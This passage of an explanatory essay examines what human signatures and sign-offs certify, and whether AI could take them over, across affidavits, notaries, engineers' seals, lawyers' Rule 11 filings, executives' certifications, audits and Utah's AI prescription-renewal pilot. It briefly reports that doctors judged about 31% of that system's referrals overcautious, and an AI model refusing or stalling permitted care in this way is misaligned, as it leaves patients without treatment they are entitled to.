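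Human lawyers can plant memories too, and the English business courts tightened their rules in 2021 partly because lawyers had been over-polishing statements. The bans on AI drafting are therefore a precaution, not a consequence of what a sworn statement is. If a witness reads an AI-drafted statement and truly remembers everything in it, "I saw" is true and the affidavit is sound. A court could lift the ban and, for example, require lawyers to record the interview and keep the recording. The Civil Justice Council was concerned that, without such records, AI-written statements could mislead and nobody would be able to tell.

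Enforcement will also be difficult. Both schemes permit software that corrects grammar and forbid software that rephrases, but the same program often does both. The Council admitted that it may soon be hard to tell when lawyers have used AI at all.

### An expert who swore to invented sources

Experts swear to an opinion based on their training, their methods and the sources they rely on, so they do not need to have seen the events in a case. In *Kohls v. Ellison*, a federal case in Minnesota, the use of AI undermined the basis for an expert's opinion, though the opinion itself was not necessarily wrong.

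The case concerned a state law against deepfakes intended to influence elections. The state's attorney general filed a declaration by Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies online deception, on the dangers of deepfakes. Hancock signed it under penalty of perjury. The declaration cited two academic articles that did not exist and gave the wrong authors for a third.

Law360's *4 Do's And Don'ts For Trial Lawyers Using Generative AI* (2025) explains how this happened. Hancock used OpenAI's GPT-4o to help with a first draft and typed "[cite]" wherever he meant to add a reference later. The model replaced the placeholders with invented references, and he did not notice. He knew and agreed with all three propositions, and he had meant to support one of them with an article of his own.

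The judge, Laura Provinzino, excluded the declaration in January 2025, writing that making these errors "shatters his credibility with this court", as quoted in Law360's *Stanford AI Expert Reamed For Erroneous AI-Generated Brief* (2025). She did not object to using AI for research, but she held that lawyers may now have to ask their experts whether they used AI before filing what the experts write.

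Hancock was not accused of perjury, and on his account he could not have committed it, because he believed what he signed. The oath is weaker when AI does the drafting, because the criminal law punishes lies and a language model mostly causes errors that the signer sincerely believes. Courts have to deter these errors by other means, such as excluding the evidence, which partly penalizes the client. For an expert, the damage to their reputation may be worse.

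Such errors could become more common. The Civil Justice Council cites a 2025 survey of 525 expert witnesses in which 20% had used AI in that role. In September 2026, CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* described a multimillion-dollar lawsuit in which an expert had used ChatGPT to help create his report.

### Police reports drafted from body cameras

Police officers now face the same problem in routine work. Products such as Axon's Draft One turn the audio from an officer's body camera into a draft report, which the officer edits and signs. California's SB 524, in force since January 2026, requires police forces to disclose on each such report that AI helped write it. The officer must sign to verify that they reviewed the report and that its facts are true and correct. For as long as the force keeps the report, it must also keep the first AI draft and a record of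 who used the program and what footage it worked from. Until the officer signs, the draft does not count as the officer's statement.

The part about reviewing is human by definition, but the part about the facts is more awkward because a camera can pick up things the officer missed. For example, a passenger might mutter "it's in the bag" during a traffic stop. The officer doesn't hear it but searches the bag and finds drugs. The software includes the remark in its draft report, which the officer reads and signs that evening. The report is accurate about what was said, but a reader will assume that the officer heard the remark, and whether the search was lawful depends on what the officer knew beforehand.

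Keeping the software's first draft helps a defence lawyer find out what the officer changed, but not what the officer remembered before reading it. Having officers dictate their own recollection before they see the software's version would protect the evidence better than a signature at the end.

### What a notary does

A notary vouches for the circumstances in which someone else signed. In the United States, notaries hold a public office that requires little training. California, one of the stricter states, requires a six-hour course and an exam. Many states base their rules on the Revised Uniform Law on Notarial Acts (RULONA), a model statute from the same commission that wrote UETA.

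Suppose an 82-year-old homeowner wants to sign a power of attorney that will let a nephew sell the house. The nephew drives her to a notary, who takes her through several steps:

1. **Appearance.** She must appear before the notary personally. The nephew can't bring in a document that she signed at home and have it notarised without her.
2. **Identity.** The notary must know her personally, see a passport, driving licence or similar document, or hear a credible witness swear to who she is.
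3. **Willingness and awareness.** The notary may refuse if not satisfied that she is competent and is signing knowingly and voluntarily.
4. **The declaration.** She declares that the signature is hers and that she signed for the purpose stated in the document.
5. **The certificate.** The notary signs and dates a short statement that she did this, names the place and usually adds a stamp.

The notary doesn't check whether the power of attorney is wise, or even whether it is legally valid.

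Her declaration is an acknowledgment, the usual form for deeds and powers of attorney. It concerns the act of signing and does not establish whether the document's contents are true. An affidavit needs a jurat instead. The notary gives the signer an oath or affirmation, the signer swears that the contents are true and normally signs then and there, and the certificate records this. The homeowner does not lie by acknowledging a document full of errors, but she may be lying if she swears to it.

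An acknowledgment depends on the notary more than an affidavit does. An affidavit's value comes from the deponent's knowledge and fear of punishment, and section 1746 shows that neither requires an officer. An acknowledgment does require one, because its purpose is to assure a stranger, such as the buyer of the house, that the right person signed willingly, and the signer cannot give that assurance about herself.

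Notaries in much of continental Europe have a larger role than American notaries. A German notary is a trained lawyer who must find out what the parties want, explain the legal consequences and read the deed aloud to them. A program that replaced a German notary would have to give legal advice, whereas one that replaced an American notary would mainly have to check a passport and have a short conversation.

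### The steps that software already performs

More than forty American states now allow remote online notarisation, in which the signer appears by live video. RULONA has included rules for it since 2018. A notary who doesn't know the signer can rely on at least two types of identity proofing by an outside company. The company's software usually examines an image of the signer's driving licence and generates a quiz from records such as past addresses. The notary must also make an audiovisual recording, which must be kept for ten years unless the state sets another period.

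Software already does most of the identity checking in a remote notarisation. It also seals the file so that later changes can be detected, keeps the log and stores the recording. The human notary still watches and talks to the signer, decides whether to go ahead, and signs the certificate.

Noticing that a signer seems confused or frightened is the most human of these tasks, but RULONA gives it surprisingly little support. It requires the notary to establish identity but only permits the notary to refuse a signer who seems confused or frightened. Florida goes further when someone signs a power of attorney or a will by video. The online notary must first ask a set list of questions, including who is in the room and who helped to prepare the document. These questions are a sensible protection, but a program could also ask them.

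### Could a program be the notary?

An app might work with no human notary involved. The homeowner would hold her passport to her phone so that the app could read its chip. She would answer questions on camera and sign, and the app would issue a certificate.

An app cannot be a notary under RULONA, which defines a notary as an individual. This restriction comes from the statute, so a legislature could change it, but it would also need to change the notary's certificate. The standard certificate says that the signer acknowledged the document "before me". An app's certificate could instead list the checks it ran and their results, which a buyer's lawyer might find more informative than a stamp. Whether legislatures should allow this depends on how the app would handle fraud, coercion and confusion.

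Deepfakes are a weaker argument for a human notary than they seem. Brinsa reports that at a meeting of the federal evidence committee in October 2026, Devin Norder of Meta said people cannot distinguish media made by recent models from authentic material. Shira Anderson of OpenAI doubted that there would ever be a scientific way to detect AI images. If both are right, a notary watching a video call is no safer than the app, and may be less safe than software that checks the passport chip. The risk of deepfakes is a reason to require the signer and notary to be in the same room, or to strengthen identity checks, and it counts against remote notarisation by people as much as by machines.

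Coercion is harder for the app to detect. If the nephew stands behind the phone, the homeowner may give the right answer to every question. A notary in the same room can ask him to wait outside and then question her again. A notary on a video call can also ask him to leave, but can't see whether he has gone. An AI system could ask good follow-up questions and, unlike some human notaries, would never rush to get to the next customer. Nobody knows how often a human notary or an AI system would catch a frightened signer, since successful coercion rarely leaves a record.

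The case for using a program to detect incapacity is similarly mixed. A notary can miss early dementia, because the signer may be charming for five minutes and most notaries have no medical training. A program could ask every signer to explain the document in their own words and compare the answer with the text. But it might wrongly refuse people who have had a stroke or speak with a strong accent, and they would need a person to overrule it.

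The best argument for keeping a human is that the app would make the same mistake everywhere. A fraudster could rehearse in private until he found answers that satisfied the app, then use them on thousands of homeowners. A nephew who fools one notary gets only one signature, and the next notary may be more suspicious. Human notaries are inconsistent, and some are careless, as when they stamped mass-signed foreclosure affidavits without seeing anyone sign. But their inconsistency makes them harder to exploit on a large scale. Better software could weaken this argument, and a company could be required to post a large bond against its errors, so this restriction is also human by prudence.

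The case for a human notary therefore varies with the document. An automated officer could probably take the oath for a routine affidavit with little harm, because federal law already doesn't require an officer. A company director who acknowledges a warehouse lease is unlikely to be confused or under a relative's control, so the app might work there too. The homeowner should see a human notary for her power of attorney, preferably in the same room and without the nephew, because she could lose the house through a mistake and may be unable to complain afterwards. RULONA's remote rules treat her document and the director's the same way, but Florida's extra questions apply only to hers.

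## What does a professional vouch for with a seal or signature?

An American notary vouches for a brief event that the notary witnessed. An engineer who seals the drawings for a bridge vouches for months of work, most of which other people may have done. Lawyers, auditors and chief executives also sign for work that they largely left to others. A signature is false if the signer skipped anything that signing certifies they did, and each profession's rules define what that includes. Having an AI agent do some of the work doesn't by itself make the signature false.

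### Engineers claim control

Each American state licenses engineers and decides when they may use their seal, a stamp that carries their name and licence number. Usually they must have been in responsible charge of the work, which the model law of NCEES, the council of the state licensing boards, defines as "direct control and personal supervision". The code of ethics of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) likewise forbids engineers to sign plans "not prepared under their direction and control".

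States enforce this against engineers who leave decisions to others. In July 1981, two suspended walkways fell at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City and killed 114 people. A change to the hanger rods had doubled the load on the connections that held up the upper walkway. The two engineers in charge of the structural design said the steel fabricator was supposed to design those connections, as was common in the trade. Missouri revoked their licences, and a state appeals court upheld the decision in 1988, ruling that they could not pass on the responsibility.

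NSPE's Board of Ethical Review applied the same ideas to AI in Case 24-2, which appears in NSPE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*. The engineer had several years' experience but relied on a senior colleague to check drafts. After the colleague retired, the engineer had to write a report on a groundwater contaminant and to design changes to the groundwater infrastructure at the same site, and used AI software for both.

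For the report, the engineer gathered the client's information, gave it to the software and refined the result with a few prompts. The engineer then checked key facts against journal articles, searched online for the phrasing in case the software had copied it, made small changes and sealed the draft. The engineer gave the design documents only a cursory review and made some adjustments to suit the site. The client found the report satisfactory, though it read as if two people had written it. The plans had misaligned dimensions and lacked safety features that local regulations required.

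The Board accepted the use of AI for the report because the engineer knew the subject and had checked the text thoroughly, which kept the report under the engineer's direction and control. But it faulted the engineer for not citing technical sources and for uploading the client's information without permission, which it treated as making the information public. The Board also had no objection in principle to using AI for the plans, but it found that the engineer acted unethically by sealing them without maintaining responsible charge.

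The Board was less clear about disclosure. In its discussion, it found that the engineer should have disclosed the software under the rule about giving credit, because the software had shaped the documents so much. But it concluded that the engineer had no duty to tell the client unless their contract required it. The conclusion is more consistent with what a seal means. By sealing the documents, the engineer claimed to have controlled the work, and the client could rely on that claim whatever software the engineer used.

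The Board has no power over licences, and, according to NSPE's *Board of Ethical Review Cases*, its opinions are not legal advice. But they show that the profession's view has been steady. In Case 90-6, decided more than 30 years ago, the Board allowed engineers to seal drawings made with computer-aided design. In Case 98-3, it condemned an engineer who bought a CD-ROM advertised as making highway design as easy as clicking a mouse, then offered services in fields where the engineer had no experience.

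### Can an engineer be in charge of an agent's work?

NSPE's definition of responsible charge requires an engineer to be "actively engaged in the engineering process, from conception to completion". The engineer must personally make the engineering decisions or supervise others who make them. Reviewing drawings without having taken part in the design is not enough.

The word "others" presumably meant people when NSPE wrote it. The Board dealt with this by comparing AI to an engineering intern. It said the engineer should set guidelines and constraints, challenge the recommendations, and accept the result only after understanding it. The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors describes AI software as a tool and notes that neither the state's practice acts nor the board's own rules directly ban it. On either view, an engineer can be in responsible charge of an agent's work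 by directing it as it happens.

Suppose an engineer asks an agent for a 20-metre footbridge that meets the local code, receives a full set of drawings the next morning and spends three days checking every number. Under NSPE's definition, the engineer should not seal the drawings. Suppose instead that the engineer chooses the type of bridge, sets the loads and the assumptions about the ground, has the agent compare three foundations, picks one and questions the calculations. The engineer may then seal the drawings, even though the agent did all the arithmetic and drew every line.

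This seems odd if both bridges are equally safe. One reason for the rule is that reviewers notice mistakes on a drawing more easily than omissions. The engineer in Case 24-2 overlooked missing safety features that someone who had started from the list of requirements would have been more likely to catch. The Board did not apply its definition strictly, though, since the engineer also checked the report after the software had drafted it. It probably helped that the engineer had observed the site for over a year and had chosen what went into the report.

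Certifying that one has checked finished work can be useful. For larger buildings in Germany, an independent checking engineer, the *Prüfingenieur*, reviews the structural calculations, and the check is valuable partly because that engineer did not make them. An American state could create a similar seal for structures that an agent designed, which would mean "I checked this" instead of "I directed this". The engineer who spent three days checking could sign it truthfully. The present ban on sealing such work is therefore human by rule, although either statement would still have to be true of the person who signed it.

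Agents' speed also makes the present rule harder to satisfy, because an engineer can't discuss every decision with an agent that makes hundreds of them in an hour. Responsible charge would then depend on which decisions the engineer had told the agent to bring back before continuing. These should include any change to a load-bearing connection.

### Lawyers claim a reasonable inquiry

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires at least one lawyer to sign every pleading and motion in their own name, unless the party has no lawyer and signs personally. As Richmond (2025), in *The Deceptively Simple Rule 11 Signature Requirement*, sets out, whoever presents the document certifies four things to the best of their knowledge, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances":

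- It has no improper purpose, such as harassment or delay.
- Existing law supports its legal arguments, or there is a serious argument for changing the law.
- Its factual claims have evidence behind them or, if it identifies them as such, probably will after further investigation.
- The evidence justifies its denials of the other side's claims, or they rest reasonably on belief or a lack of information.

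In Thomas More's time, according to Richmond, a lawyer's signature in the English courts showed only that the lawyer had checked the document's form. The idea that it vouched for good grounds seems to date from the 1800s. The version of Rule 11 that the US Supreme Court applied in *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel* in 1989 required signers to certify that they had read the document. The current version requires a reasonable inquiry and doesn't mention reading, but a lawyer who filed a brief without reading it would struggle to show they had made one.

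In *Pavelic* the court also held that a lawyer who signs a filing is stating that he "personally has applied his own judgment". A colleague can do the research, but the signer must decide for himself whether the law and the facts justify the filing.

This certificate deals with AI errors better than an oath does. Perjury requires a lie, whereas a court can sanction a lawyer who sincerely believed an invented case was real if a reasonable lawyer would have looked it up. When an opponent asks for sanctions, the lawyer has 21 days to withdraw or correct the document. But the lawyer has no such period when the judge raises the problem, so some federal appeals courts then require bad faith, which means a lawyer who was merely careless may escape a Rule 11 penalty there.

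### How much checking is enough?

The American Bar Association is a voluntary body whose ethics opinions guide state regulators. In Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, it advised that how much a lawyer must check an AI's output depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer who uses AI to summarise a large set of contracts need not read them all if they have already tested the tool on a smaller set and found its summaries accurate. But before filing anything in court, lawyers must review the AI's output, including the analysis and citations, and correct any errors. They must also supervise the people in their firm who use such tools.

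California has adopted a stricter rule by statute. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 574 in the autumn of 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the text in CalMatters' *SB 574* (2026), lawyers may not "delegate the practice of law to generative artificial intelligence". They must take reasonable steps to verify its output, keep confidential information out of systems that outsiders can access, and tell the court when they have used AI for a document they file. The act also amends the state's equivalent of Rule 11 to require that a lawyer responsible for a court filing has "personally verified" every citation in it.

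The law firm Holland & Knight, quoted by Carolino (2026), in *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys' generative AI use*, points out that this covers every citation, including one from a paralegal or an old brief. It thinks verifying AI output may mean confirming that a cited case exists, is still good law and supports the point it is cited for.

Legislators softened the clause late in its passage. An earlier version required "the" lawyer responsible to have "personally read and verified" each citation, according to Farella Braun + Martel's *SB 574 Advances* (2026). The final version drops "read and" and lets "an" attorney responsible do the verifying. A team can therefore divide up the citations, and a lawyer might verify one without reading the whole judgment. But the lawyer would probably still need to read at least the relevant passage to confirm that a case supports a point.

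Under Rule 11, what counts as a reasonable inquiry could change as tools improve. If a citation checker became more accurate than any junior lawyer, a federal judge might eventually accept reliance on it. California's rule doesn't allow this, because "personally verified" means verified by a person. An agent can open 40 cases and put each relevant passage beside the sentence it supports, but a lawyer still has to look at all 40. Farella Braun + Martel doubt that the act will deter lawyers from using AI. The State Bar of California expects lawyers to use AI more, and it rewrote its guidance in 2026 specifically to address agentic systems, according to Daily Journal's *New guidance, proposed rule changes on generative AI in legal practice* (2026).

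### A $2,500 sanction in Delaware

In January 2026 Richard Rollo, a partner at the law firm Richards, Layton & Finger, signed a brief in *Leiske v. Kidd*, a dispute about the advance payment of legal fees. The case was in Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears corporate disputes and has its own version of Rule 11. Rollo had used an AI search tool, Perplexity Enterprise, to help draft and shorten the arguments. A junior lawyer and a paralegal checked the citations, and Rollo filed the brief without verifying them himself.

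Five days later, opposing counsel told the court that the brief contained invented quotations and legal principles. Rollo filed a correction the next day, but it mostly removed the quotation marks and kept the false descriptions. For example, the corrected brief still cited a case as support for a principle about the financial stakes of fiduciaries, people with a legal duty to act for others. The case is about spending a company's money for personal benefit and doesn't mention that principle. Rollo complained that the other side should have raised the errors privately first.

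In July, the judge ordered Rollo and the firm to explain why they should not face sanctions. Will (2026) wrote in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* that a lawyer's signature on a filing is "not a procedural formality", and that a lawyer cannot meet the duty of inquiry by relying on a paralegal, "much less on an artificial intelligence program".

*Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that on 13 November the court ordered Rollo to pay $2,500 personally. Rollo chaired his firm's AI subcommittee. The court saw no point in sending him for training in AI ethics, because he had already completed several courses and led such training himself. His clients had won the fee dispute in February, so the brief had argued for the right result, but its grounds were defective. The signature certified an inquiry into the law that the signer had not made.

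The firm paid nothing. Delaware's rule makes a law firm jointly responsible for its lawyers' violations unless there are exceptional circumstances. According to Brinsa, the court found such circumstances in the firm's AI policy, which required an experienced lawyer to review AI output, and in the training that more than 200 employees had completed. In effect, the policy and training excused the firm but could not replace the inquiry that Rollo had certified, so the court still judged Rollo by the document.

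Lawyers who share a brief often assume that someone else has checked it. In *Lexos v. Overstock*, a patent case before the US District Court for the District of Kansas, the lawyers had divided their responses to several motions among themselves, but the court treated the duty to verify as one they could not delegate. A federal magistrate judge in Delaware was more lenient with a local lawyer who had received a faulty brief at the last minute. According to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, the judge found all three lawyers in violation but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only the other two.

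Penalties tend to be small. In February the Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, also ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 after he had not checked an AI-drafted brief and was not forthcoming about it. In September New Mexico's highest court fined a lawyer $5,000 and held him in contempt over his brief in a murder appeal. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* reports that the brief contained testimony from witnesses ChatGPT had made up. The court also referred him to the disciplinary board, which could impose a far heavier penalty.

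### Are invented citations becoming rarer?

Damien Charlotin, a researcher who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about filings with AI-invented material. It held 2,334 cases by late November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Charlotin recorded 462 cases in the first quarter of the year, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 by then in the fourth. At that pace the fourth quarter would total about 200, though recent decisions may take time to reach the database.

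Charlotin attributes the fall mainly to better AI models and tools, and doesn't consider the problem major. His figures probably show that wholly invented cases are becoming rarer. They are weaker evidence about errors like Rollo's, where a brief describes a real case falsely. The database includes only errors that someone noticed and a court wrote about. An opponent can expose an invented case by searching for its name, but has to read a real one to find out that the brief misdescribes it.

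When AI tools often invented cases, lawyers could catch many of the errors by confirming that each case existed. As the tools improve, that quick check will catch fewer of the remaining errors, and a reasonable inquiry will increasingly mean reading the cases.

### Executives certify a review and a system

Chief executives sign for far more than they could check themselves. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The act requires a public company's chief executive and chief financial officer to sign two certifications with each annual and quarterly report.

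| | Section 302 | Section 906 |
|---|---|---|
| What each officer certifies | They have reviewed the report. To their knowledge, it is not misleading and presents the company's finances fairly. They are responsible for the company's internal controls and have evaluated them. | The report fully complies with the reporting requirements of securities law and presents the company's finances fairly. |
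| Penalty for a false certification | No criminal penalty of its own, but the Securities and Exchange Commission can bring a civil case | Up to $1 million and 10 years in prison if the officer knew; up to $5 million and 20 years if the violation was wilful |

Both certificates concern "material" matters, meaning those important to an investor, so a small error in one division's travel expenses doesn't make either certificate false. Internal controls are the checks that a company builds into its own work, such as requiring two people to approve a large payment. Because executives depend on other people, Section 302 requires these controls to ensure that "others" within the company bring important information to the officers who sign.

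Many companies also collect internal certificates before the chief financial officer signs. The controller of each division, for example, might certify that she has reconciled its accounts, reported all its large contracts and knows of no fraud. This sub-certification isn't required by law and doesn't transfer the chief financial officer's duty. The chief financial officer must still review the report, evaluate the controls, and tell the auditors and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses and any fraud by people who run the controls. An officer who receives a credible warning that a certificate is false can't simply rely on it.

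Sub-certificates can nevertheless protect the person at the top, because the criminal penalties depend on what that person knew. Prosecutors charged Richard Scrushy, former head of the hospital company HealthSouth, under the new act in 2003, after a fraud of about $2.7 billion. Five former finance chiefs pleaded guilty. Scrushy's lawyers argued that subordinates had hidden the fraud from him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005. In a civil case in 2009, a judge held him responsible and ordered him to pay about $2.9 billion.

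An AI agent that reconciles a division's accounts doesn't fit easily into this chain. It can report that every account balances, but the chief financial officer has less reason to trust that report than a controller's certificate. A controller who certifies something false may lose her job or face prosecution, which gives her a motive to check. The agent has no comparable stake, so the officer needs results from testing the agent. In practice the agent becomes one of the controls that the officer certifies having evaluated, as accounting software already is. The controller can still sign for her division if she has tested the agent and checked enough of its work.

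Checking a sample can be enough for a set of accounts because the certificates allow for small errors. Sampling would not satisfy California's rule on citations, under which a single unverified case is a violation. An agent can therefore take over more of the checking for accounts than for a brief, even though the accounts may involve billions of dollars.

### When a firm signs as a firm

The Linux kernel's documentation states that only humans can legally certify a patch, but some other certificates don't need an individual's signature. An audit report, for example, gives an outside accountant's opinion on whether a company's financial statements are fair. For American public companies, the audit firm signs the report in its own name, such as "Deloitte & Touche LLP", and no individual has to sign.

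The audit firm states that it conducted the audit under the standards of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the regulator, which required it to obtain "reasonable assurance" that the financial statements contain no material error or fraud. As with the other professional signatures, the firm is vouching for its inquiry, not guaranteeing that the accounts are correct.

Some countries also require a person's name. A United Kingdom statute requires the senior auditor in charge to sign in their own name on behalf of the firm, but provides that signing does not expose them to additional civil liability. European Union law also requires at least the auditor who carried out the audit for the firm to sign. The American regulator considered requiring a partner's signature, but decided in 2015 to have firms name the partner on a separate public form.

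It is not clear how much a personal signature improves the work. In *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature*, Joseph Carcello and Chan Li (2013) found that several measures of audit quality improved in Britain when partners were required to sign, and that audit fees rose. The change coincided with the financial crisis, which makes its effect harder to isolate. Lauren Cunningham and colleagues (2019) found no clear improvement in the United States when firms began to name partners on a form. Signing may make partners more careful than being named on a form does, but the difference between the two countries could have other causes.

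A firm's signature can vouch for more work than any one person's could, even though people decide when the firm signs. A partner leads each American audit, and a second reviewer must approve the report before the firm releases it, but neither has seen all the evidence. When a firm audits a bank with offices in 60 countries, its opinion is based on work by hundreds of people, and no single person could truthfully claim to have done or checked it all. The firm can make that claim because it organised the work and kept the records.

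The firm can also be liable. Investors can sue it, and the regulator can fine it or end its registration. Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, gave up its public-company audits in 2002 after a jury convicted it of obstructing justice. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm. Thousands of employees who had never worked on the Enron account lost their jobs, which is one reason philosophers still argue about whether a company can be responsible in its own right.

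An AI agent has no assets or registration to lose, but an audit firm that uses agents has both. If agents did all the testing on an audit and no partner supervised the work, the firm's signed statement that it had followed the present audit standards would be false, because those standards require supervision. States also generally require licensed accountants to own most of an accounting firm. Regulators and legislatures could change both requirements, and the firm could then truthfully certify that it had followed the new standards even if no accountant had looked at the accounts.

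Investors might have good reason not to trust an audit report without a human signer. The same AI agent might miss the same fraud at hundreds of companies, and an experienced auditor may notice that a finance director is avoiding a question. But these are practical concerns, which test results could weaken. An audit report could do without a human signer more easily than other documents that professionals sign, because the signature on it already belongs to an organisation.

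A chief executive's certificate under section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act begins by stating that "the signing officer has reviewed the report". Congress could remove those words and let the company certify its own accounts, but while they remain, an executive who lets an agent apply their signature to a report they haven't read is certifying a review that never took place, even if every figure is correct.

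## Which clinical decisions need a clinician's sign-off?

A sign-off is a qualified person's recorded approval, after which a document or decision takes effect. For example, a doctor's signature on a prescription allows a pharmacist to dispense a drug they otherwise couldn't. A clinician who signs off vouches for a judgement, as an executive does when signing a certificate, but the clinician's sign-off usually also determines what happens to a patient next. Regulators have let software take over a few medical sign-offs, so there is now some evidence of what a clinician's approval adds.

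### What clinicians sign

| Document | What the sign-off allows | Who may sign in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Prescription | A pharmacist can dispense the drug | A practitioner with a state licence to prescribe, under the federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act and state licensing laws |
| Imaging report | The treating doctor can act on the findings | For mammograms, a qualified physician, under the federal Mammography Quality Standards Act. For most other scans, state licensing laws and insurers' payment rules decide |
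| Death certificate | The family can hold a funeral, claim life insurance and settle the estate | Usually a treating doctor, medical examiner or coroner, under state law. Many states also allow nurse practitioners |
| Insurer's refusal of care | The insurer need not pay for the treatment | In California, a licensed physician or other competent licensed professional, under SB 1120 |

Rules require a person to perform all four acts, and legislatures could open any of them to software, but the reasons for requiring a person differ. A radiologist's report is an expert opinion on an image, and software can produce one too. A death certificate also gives an opinion. The doctor who completes the US standard form states the cause of death "to the best of my knowledge", often without having seen the patient die. But the doctor must also notice when a death looks suspicious and report it to a coroner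 or medical examiner.

A doctor's personal signature is a weak safeguard on a death certificate. Harold Shipman, an English family doctor convicted in 2000 of murdering 15 patients, certified many of his victims' deaths as natural. He had a licence, knew the patients and signed in person, but there was no independent check. Since September 2024, a second doctor in England and Wales has had to review every death that does not go to a coroner. Software that looked for unusual death rates could help with that review, even if the law never let it sign a certificate.

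### Why California lets software approve care but not refuse it

Suppose a surgeon asks a health insurer to pay for an MRI scan of a patient's knee. Under SB 1120, in force since January 2025, the insurer's software may not deny, delay or modify the scan because it is medically unnecessary. A licensed professional who is competent in the clinical issue must make that decision, after considering the surgeon's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances. The usual reading is that software may still approve the scan, although one sentence of the act reserves any determination of medical necessity to a clinician.

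This one-sided rule makes sense. If the software approves the scan, the surgeon's judgement stands, and a mistake mostly costs the insurer money. If it refuses, it overrules a clinician who has examined the patient, and the patient may go untreated. The insurer also has a financial incentive to refuse.

The rule therefore requires a human mainly as a precaution. But SB 1120 requires a person to review the case, so a doctor's signature on a refusal would be false if the doctor had not considered it. The law sets no minimum time for that review, and insurers have had doctors sign refusals in bulk. It also does not cover refusals made because a policy excludes a treatment altogether, and California generally can't apply it to employers' self-funded health plans, which federal law governs.

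### Utah's waiver for prescription renewals

In a prescription renewal, as in an insurer's approval, a clinician has already chosen the drug, but that choice may be a year old and the patient's health may have changed since. In January 2026 Utah became the first state to let an AI system decide whether to renew a prescription. The system belongs to Doctronic, which markets itself as an AI doctor, according to physician Eric Bressman's *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (2026).

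The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend state rules for companies that want to test AI products. Its *Draft Agreement* (2026) sets the terms for Doctronic. Despite the title, the parties signed it in October 2025. It runs for 12 months, with one possible extension of up to 12 more.

The state's licensing division promised not to enforce certain laws, including the ban on practising without a licence, as long as Doctronic followed the agreement. The state did not license the software. The promise also protects any clinician whose only part in a renewal is "being the named prescriber", so a prescription can carry the name of a doctor who never looked at the case.

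The doctor's name would mislead a reader who took it to mean that the doctor had assessed the patient. The agreement reduces this problem by requiring Doctronic to tell pharmacists which renewals are AI-generated. Leaving the name off would be more honest, but federal law still expects a licensed prescriber, which is presumably why the name is included.

A patient who wants more lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug, first proves her identity and photographs the bottle or label. The software checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national database of prescription records. It then asks whether the drug is working and about any side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent health changes. If her answers fit clinical guidelines, it sends a 30-, 60- or 90-day renewal to her pharmacy; otherwise, it refers her to a doctor. The fee was $4 at launch, according to Medical Economics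 (2026).

The system covers about 190 drugs, from melatonin and ibuprofen to antidepressants and blood thinners. It may not renew controlled substances, start a new drug or change a treatment plan.

Doctors reduce their review of renewals in three phases. In the first, a doctor reviews every renewal before the pharmacy receives it. In the second, doctors review every renewal afterwards. In the third, the software renews prescriptions on its own, and doctors check 5–10% of renewals each month. Under the signed agreement, the first phase covers 250 patients and the second covers the next 1,000. However, Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) describes 250 and then 1,000 requests for each group of medicines, and Medical Economics also reported that the first count applies to each drug class. Separate counts would be much safer, because 250 uneventful renewals of allergy tablets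 are little evidence that the software can safely renew blood thinners.

### What the pilot's data show

In May, Utah published results from the first five months of its AI prescribing pilot. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor. Doctors thought 31% of those referrals were overcautious.

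Doctronic has publicly cited 97% agreement with human doctors, a generous figure because it counts every renewal that either of two doctors found appropriate. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the first doctor agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals, and that a second doctor reviewed the cases where the first wanted more information.

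At those rates, the software would recommend renewal for 720 of every 1,000 requests. The first doctor would agree with about 655, and a second would agree with about 43 of the remaining 65. That would leave about 22 renewals that neither doctor would find appropriate based on the information the software had gathered.

Some of the disagreement is ordinary disagreement between doctors. Utah officials reported in *Healthcare AI*, their slides for the medical board, that reviewers agreed with the software as often as they agreed with each other. But the reviewers in the five-month data were Doctronic's own physicians, and they worked from information the software had collected, so they could easily have missed a problem its questions didn't cover.

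Later figures look less impressive. The Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained data for January to September, which radio station KUER published on 22 October. Nonalgorithmic reports that patients made 2,317 requests and the AI completed fewer than 600. Reviewers flagged safety concerns in 13 renewals where both doctors disagreed with the software. Ten volunteer clinicians are now reviewing the company's data for the state.

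The AI completes about a quarter of requests but recommends renewal in 72% of cases, and these figures seem hard to reconcile. The earlier 72% figure may leave out requests that ended before any clinical decision, for example because the drug was not on the list. If the 13 flagged renewals were among the roughly 600 that the AI completed, they made up a little over 2% of them, close to the 3% that neither doctor approved in the first five months.

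Two or three such renewals in a hundred may be tolerable in phase one, since a doctor should stop them before the pharmacy fills them. In phase two, the patient might already be taking the pills when a doctor objected. In phase three, most such cases would never reach a doctor. The pilot was still in phase one seven months after launch, according to Fierce Healthcare, so its early safety record reflects the software and doctors together. *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status report from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy after about three months, states that officials had received no reports of serious safety incidents but also had no robust evidence of benefits.

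### Does every renewal need a fresh judgement?

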